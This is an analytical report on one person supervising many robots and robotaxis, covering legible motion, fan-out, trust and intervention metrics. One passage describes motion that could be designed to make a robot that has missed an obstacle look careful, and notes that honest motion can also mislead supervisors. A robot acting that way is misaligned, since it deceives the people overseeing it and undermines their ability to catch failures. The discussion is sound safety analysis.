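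Slowing down may not reassure every supervisor, because people tend to step in when progress stalls. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this pattern in every participant and every task. Similarly, novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to progress. A robot that brakes early for a wall might therefore calm a supervisor who worries about crashes but alarm one who is watching for stuck robots. Where there is room, the robot can avoid this problem by turning early, which lets it keep its speed.

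### Lights, displays and requests for help

A robot could also switch on a light when it detects an obstacle. This takes no detour or extra time, and it works in a narrow aisle where the robot has no room to exaggerate a turn. A display could show the detections of all six robots in one place. McPherson objects that no signal will convince people if the robot isn't acting accordingly, and that supervisors have to be wary of faults in the same software that controls the light. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) similarly relies mainly on motion to make a robot understandable. Where motion leaves doubt, it recommends that the robot yield or ask for clarification.

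Recent experiments with explicit signals have often studied machines that ask for help, which is a different problem from showing that they are safe. The two driving-simulator studies in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) varied where a request to take over appeared and whether the driver had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to respond. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors while checking the objects it had identified. When an alert appeared, they decided whether the robot needed help and, if so, placed waypoints for it to follow.

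A request for help is useful when the robot can tell that it is in difficulty. A robot that has failed to detect a bollard can't tell, so it sends no request, and a supervisor who has learned to wait for alerts will wait too long. If each robot instead turns on a light when it detects an obstacle, the supervisor has to notice which robot's light is missing. This is harder than responding to an alarm, and a broken bulb looks the same as a missed obstacle.

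*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that when the same conversational agent gives directions, explains hazards and helps with control, people who trust it for its good advice may also come to trust its driving. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot that announces its route clearly may seem more observant than it is.

### Reassurance from a robot that has missed the obstacle

Motion chosen to reassure the supervisor could do so even when the robot is unsafe. McPherson's formula finds the best evidence for H₁, assuming that H₁ is true. A designer could use the same calculation to make a blind robot look careful. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

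An honest robot can also mislead people. It may turn early because its route bends there, even though it has missed the bollard. Suppose robots detect 80% of obstacles, and 95% of those that detect one turn early. If 10% of the robots that miss it also turn early, then only 2.6% of early turners have missed the obstacle, compared with 82% of the robots that don't turn early, so the motion separates the two groups well. If 30% of the robots that miss it turn early, 7.3% of early turners have missed it. With the earlier penalties for crashes and needless stops, the supervisor should step in whenever the risk exceeds 5%. The supervisor should therefore leave early turners alone only if fewer than 20% of the robots that miss the obstacle turn early.

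Engineers can measure that share by deleting an obstacle from the robot's map, letting the robot drive past the obstacle's location, and counting how often the path still looks like avoidance. They should also keep general caution separate from the signal. A robot that slows down at every corner may be safer as a result, but its slowing no longer shows that it has detected anything. In McPherson's objective, the obstacle appears in J₁ only if the robot has detected it, so the signal is only as reliable as the sensors. If the sensors place the bollard half a metre from its true position, the robot will turn clearly and without hesitation, but around the wrong spot.

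A supervisor who sees a car steer wide around one obstacle may also conclude that it detects obstacles well in general, and look elsewhere. In the Berkeley team task, this would be a mistake, because cars detected each obstacle independently and avoiding one was no evidence that a car would detect the next. More conspicuous avoidance would make the mistake more tempting.

Questionnaires won't reveal whether this happens. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* warns that favourable ratings don't show that people rely on a vehicle when they should, and mentions passengers who gave good ratings while trying to get round the vehicle's refusal to speed. Liu and colleagues' questions have a similar weakness, because someone who always assumed that the robot had understood would have answered correctly every time it had. The researchers say that they didn't directly test a robot that was confident but wrong,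 and that legible assistance could make its mistake harder to ignore in that case.

Even when the signal is false, braking gives the supervisor more time to intervene than a light does. If a robot has slowed to 3 metres per second at 4.5 metres from the wall, the supervisor has 1.125 seconds before it can no longer stop. If it is still travelling at 4 metres per second at that distance, the supervisor has 0.625 seconds. When a light comes on by mistake, the robot is still moving at full speed, and the supervisor has probably stopped watching it.

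## Are fewer interventions always better when one person watches many robots?

With a single robot, a false positive takes a few seconds of the supervisor's time and briefly delays the robot. In a team, it can also lead to a crash if another robot needs help during those seconds.

Suppose each robot approaches an obstacle once a minute on average and fails to detect 20% of them, as in the Berkeley team task. Suppose also that each intervention keeps the supervisor busy for 5 seconds, and that any other robot that needs help during that time crashes. Let a be the share of the supervisor's time that handling every alarm would take. If alarms come at random times, a standard result from queueing theory is that the supervisor is busy a/(1 + a) of the time, so the same share of the robots that need help will crash.

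| Share of safe robots that the supervisor stops | Robots in trouble that crash, team of 6 | Robots in trouble that crash, team of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 23% | 38% |
| 2.3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 9% | 17% |

Almost all of the avoidable crashes are gone by the third row. If the supervisor judges each robot once, that row corresponds to robots that start avoiding obstacles at μ + 2σ. The last row shows crashes that no adaptation to the supervisor can prevent, because the supervisor must also divide attention among the robots that really need help. Only better sensors, quicker interventions or a smaller team would reduce those crashes.

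A firm might respond to a fall in false positives by adding robots. If it starts with six robots and a 50% false positive rate, adapts the robots to lower the rate to 2.3%, and then doubles the team, crashes per robot will fall by about a fifth, but total crashes will rise by about 55%.

### How many robots can one person handle?

Researchers had a way of calculating team size long before the Berkeley study. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work effectively without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then has to spend on it before they can leave it alone again. The number of robots that one person can handle is the fan-out:

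fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that works alone for 50 seconds after each 10-second interaction takes up a sixth of a person's time, so the fan-out, the number of such robots one person can manage, is 6. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use similar measurements to work out the largest manageable team, check which mixes of robots are feasible and predict how well a team will perform.

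The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need attention one after another and that switching takes no time. In practice, workload can rise with each robot added, and people who switch between robots can lose track of what each one is doing. Reported fan-outs range from less than one, where a single robot needs two or three operators, to between 12 and 16. Simulations suggest that teams do better when operators have some spare capacity than when they work close to their limit.

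Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead use activity time, how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A robot may be able to act alone for a minute even though nobody would want to leave it alone for that long. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

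This is the gap between the true safe set and the supervisor's safe set, measured in time instead of distance. Suppose the robot above can work alone for 50 seconds. If the supervisor thinks it can manage only 20 and checks on it that often, the simple formula gives three robots instead of six, which wastes capacity. If the supervisor thinks it can manage 80 seconds, the formula gives nine robots, but the supervisor will miss the moment when each one needs help and return 30 seconds late.

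### Robots that nobody is looking at

The Berkeley model assumes that the supervisor sees every robot all the time. Even the noisy supervisor, who can judge a robot too late, is always watching it. The model can therefore predict how false positives change when the robots adapt, but not the misses caused by divided attention.

Suppose the supervisor in the wall example looks at six robots in turn, for half a second each, and so returns to each robot every 3 seconds. The robots approach the wall at 4 metres per second, and the supervisor's margin lies 4.5 metres from it. If the robots have adapted with α = μ, the supervisor has 0.625 seconds to notice one that has failed to detect the wall. The chance that the supervisor looks at that robot during at least part of that time is (0.625 + 0.5)/3, or 38%.

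If the robots brake at μ + 2σ instead, which is 6.5 metres from the wall when σ is 1 metre, the supervisor has 1.125 seconds and the chance rises to 54%. Both figures are overestimates, because even a glimpse in the last hundredth of a second counts as enough.

The fan-out formula also applies here if neglect time is how long the supervisor can look away from a robot without missing the warning, and interaction time is one glance. With α = μ, the fan-out is 0.625/0.5 + 1, or 2.25, so a supervisor can watch two robots and catch every warning. With α = μ + 2σ, it is 3.25, so they can watch three. Early braking can therefore let one person safely supervise a larger team, even if that person never makes a false positive.

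Real supervisors can choose which robot to watch instead of checking them in a fixed order. They can ignore a robot in open space and watch one nearing a bollard, which lets them handle more than three. Their misses should come mostly when several robots approach obstacles at once. Researchers could test this by recording where people look. Without those recordings, a miss that happened because the person was watching another robot would be treated in the model as a late judgement.

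### Does a fall in false positives mean more trust?

McPherson and colleagues treat false positives as a sign that the supervisor lacks trust in the robots, and measure increases in trust by decreases in false positives. They also use the number of interventions as an indirect measure of mental strain. However, their questionnaire found no significant increase in trust.

The measure conflicts with the paper's own model. Adapting the robots eliminates an idealised supervisor's false positives without changing the supervisor's beliefs or the margin they want. A supervisor who thinks the brakes are half as strong as they are will still think so, but will intervene less because the robots no longer do the things that worry them.

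Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour such as leaving a robot alone. Trust is roughly the expectation that a machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. It is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little override it when it is working well.

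A supervisor's reliance on a robot in a team may not reflect their trust in it. A supervisor with five other robots to watch may leave one alone without trusting it. If they have nothing else to do, they may stop a robot they trust, just in case. Banik and Hovakimyan describe the same ambiguity in their model of overrides, where an operator may defer to the machine for longer because they trust it or because they are tired.

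A small error in trust may do no harm, but a slightly larger one can do a lot. Suppose the robots miss 20% of obstacles, and the penalties are again 100 for a crash and 5 for a needless stop. The supervisor has to decide before seeing whether a robot will brake, and should stop it if the risk of a crash exceeds 5%. A supervisor who thinks the robots miss 10% of obstacles trusts them too much but still stops every one, so the average loss per approach is 4, the same as with calibrated trust. But if the supervisor thinks they miss only 4%, none are stopped and the average loss is 20.

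The classic evidence that people rely too much on reliable machines is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants had to catch the failures of an automated monitoring system while doing other tasks by hand. They caught far fewer when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught most failures.

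That difference may explain why Wang and colleagues found the reverse. Their participants each watched a single robot arm, and they missed fewer failures of the competent robot than of the incompetent one. A supervisor watching a whole team is more like the participants who had other tasks, and is probably more prone to over-reliance than experiments with one robot suggest.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people whose warning system often gave false alarms responded less readily to its warnings and also relied on it less when it was silent. In the Berkeley setting, the warning is the robot's own movement. A supervisor whose robots always head straight for obstacles and turn at the last moment may learn to ignore this, and so respond late to a robot that isn't going to turn. They may also start checking robots that are nowhere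 near an obstacle. Ignoring the movement reduces interventions and the extra checking uses up attention, but neither is a sign of calibrated trust.

### The same fall, for better or worse

The table shows three ways interventions could fall by half, using invented numbers for 100 approaches. At first, 20 robots miss the obstacle. The last column counts 5 for each false positive and 100 for each miss.

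| | Robots that needed help and got it | False positives | Misses | Total interventions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 18 | 40 | 2 | 58 | 400 |
| Robots avoid obstacles earlier | 19 | 10 | 1 | 29 | 150 |
| Sensors miss only 10 obstacles | 9 | 20 | 1 | 29 | 200 |
| Supervisor pays less attention | 10 | 19 | 10 | 29 | 1,095 |

A manager who saw only the total would think that the last three teams were doing equally well. Counting false positives separately doesn't solve the problem, because they fall by more than half when the supervisor pays less attention. That is a larger reduction than the Learned robots achieved in the Berkeley study.

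The number of misses is also hard to interpret without knowing how many robots needed help. A supervisor who misses one of 20 robots in trouble catches 95% of them, while a supervisor who misses one of 10 catches 90%. The supervisor of the team with better sensors is therefore slightly less effective than the supervisor of the team that avoids obstacles earlier, although both missed one robot.

### Robotaxi fleets that ask for help

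Large fleets of autonomous vehicles now exist, but most of the people who support them are not supervisors in the sense used here. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. That is about 43 vehicles per agent.

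Other fleets have lower ratios. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three in Saudi Arabia. Its competitor Pony AI had 20. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. A ratio can therefore reflect a regulator's caution or a new market as well as what the vehicles can do.

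Nobody could watch 43 moving cars for missed obstacles. Waymo's agents instead respond to requests, which a car sends when it meets an ambiguous situation. An agent from a general pool answers, usually within seconds, with information or advice that the car can use or reject. In a letter to US senator Edward Markey, Waymo states that agents don't monitor vehicles to identify when they should intervene, and that the requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

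Markey had asked seven companies about their remote staff, and the others described similar systems. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says its specialists respond only to triggers from the vehicle, and that a lorry that gets no answer should pull off the motorway or make another safe manoeuvre by itself. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before asking for help. Tesla gives people the most control. Its operators respond to a queue of requests, but as a last resort they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

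In these fleets, the vehicle's software determines when a person becomes involved. This resembles the doubt threshold in HG-DAgger more than a human safe set. A car won't request help with a bollard it has failed to detect, so the remote agents can't offer the protection that the Berkeley supervisor does. The companies rely on the car's own sensors and software to prevent that kind of crash.

Delay is a practical reason for this choice. Waymo reports a median delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction for its agents abroad, so a remote stop button would take effect half a second after an event on the road, even if the agent reacted instantly. A car travelling at 13 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour) covers 6.5 metres in that time. A remote supervisor would need a margin at least that much larger than someone in the car, and would therefore stop many more cars needlessly.

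A fleet that asks for help can also fail when many robots ask at once. The fan-out formula doesn't cover this, because it assumes that requests are spread out over time. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood motionless at junctions. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Waymo later said a surge in requests had overwhelmed its remote assistance. If one in ten of 3,000 cars asked for help at once, 70 agents would face 300 requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tells Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, which makes the staff's spare attention a limit on the size of the fleet.

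The person who answers a robot's request can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after the car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the incident. An intervention log would record a prompt answer to a request, so this failure would count as neither a false positive nor a miss.

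Regulators have started to set rules for this work. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces licence, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Senator Markey's office says there are no federal standards for remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he has urged federal safety officials to investigate the practice.

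Drone regulators have traditionally limited team size directly. The standard US rule for small drones, Part 107, has long restricted a pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. A fixed limit is easy to enforce but doesn't account for neglect time, so the same limit applies to a drone that needs constant steering and one that can fly a whole route alone.

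### What intervention counts leave out

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people help their vehicles. His office argues that this hides how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo objects in its letter that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says that companies don't measure such figures in a standard way, so comparing them could mislead people.

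The companies clearly benefit from secrecy, but the objection has some merit. A car that asks for help whenever it is slightly unsure will make many requests, but it may be safer than one that rarely asks. Requests that the car resolves by itself correspond to false positives, except that they waste an agent's time only if the agent has started on them.

Waymo's other figures still imply a limit on how much help its cars can receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Agents therefore can't spend more than about 106 seconds on the average ride, or 11 seconds per mile, even if they are never idle. The true figure is probably well below this. This rules out continuous remote driving but would allow several short requests on every ride.

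Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, which it credits to better lane changes and avoidance. These are shares of interactions, so they don't show whether interactions have become less frequent overall. If the total had stayed the same, interactions involving these obstacles would have fallen by 93%. If the total had tripled, they would have fallen by 80%, but all other interactions would be 28 times as common.

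California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning any time a test vehicle left autonomous mode, even if the driver took over only as a precaution. The California DMV dropped this requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a fault that kept the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking and vehicles that get stuck.

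The old count depended on both the car's faults and the driver's safe set. Two companies with identical cars could report very different numbers if one had more cautious drivers, and a company could improve its record by encouraging drivers to wait longer, as in the last row of the table above. The new rule removes that incentive, but someone has to decide what prompted each takeover. A driver who brakes early never finds out whether the car would have braked, though engineers can often settle this afterwards by checking the log to see whether the car had detected the obstacle.

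The change removes data that is useful for estimating safe sets. Precautionary takeovers are the best evidence of where a driver's boundary lies, though they are of little use for judging how safe the car is.

No type of intervention count includes the failures that a supervisor misses. A company learns about these when they lead to a crash or near-crash, which is rare. It could measure them earlier by testing supervisors on known failures. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. A similar test, using obstacles that the car failed to detect, would show how often supervisors notice them and how that rate changes with the number of vehicles on the screen.

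### Does any operator adapt its vehicles to individual supervisors?

None of the seven companies mentions adjusting its vehicles to the person who supports them, though they do measure how individuals perform. May Mobility regularly checks each agent's results in a database of remote interactions, and turns sessions that could have gone better into training simulations. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a vehicle and resolve a request. In each case the company uses the data to change how the person works, while the Berkeley method would change how the robot moves.

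It's unlikely that any of the companies does this, given how they organise the work, though the letters can't rule it out because the companies withheld many of their internal procedures as trade secrets. A personal safe set suits someone who stays with the same robots, but Waymo's agents may never deal with the same car twice in a shift. Agents who only answer questions also produce no data on where they would have stepped in.

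Handling time is the interaction time in the fan-out formula, so a company that halves it can support nearly twice as many vehicles with the same staff. But agents who feel pressed to answer quickly may make more mistakes, so it makes sense to score correctness as well as speed. After an agent makes a mistake, Waymo suspends their certification until they have retrained.

Personal safe sets would be more useful where someone still watches the vehicle, as test drivers do. A test driver sits in one car for hours and can take over at any moment, and the company already records each takeover. But fewer takeovers could be a problem, because part of the test driver's job is to find out what the car does wrong. If the car learns to avoid everything that worries the driver, the company will learn less about how the car behaves close to its limits.
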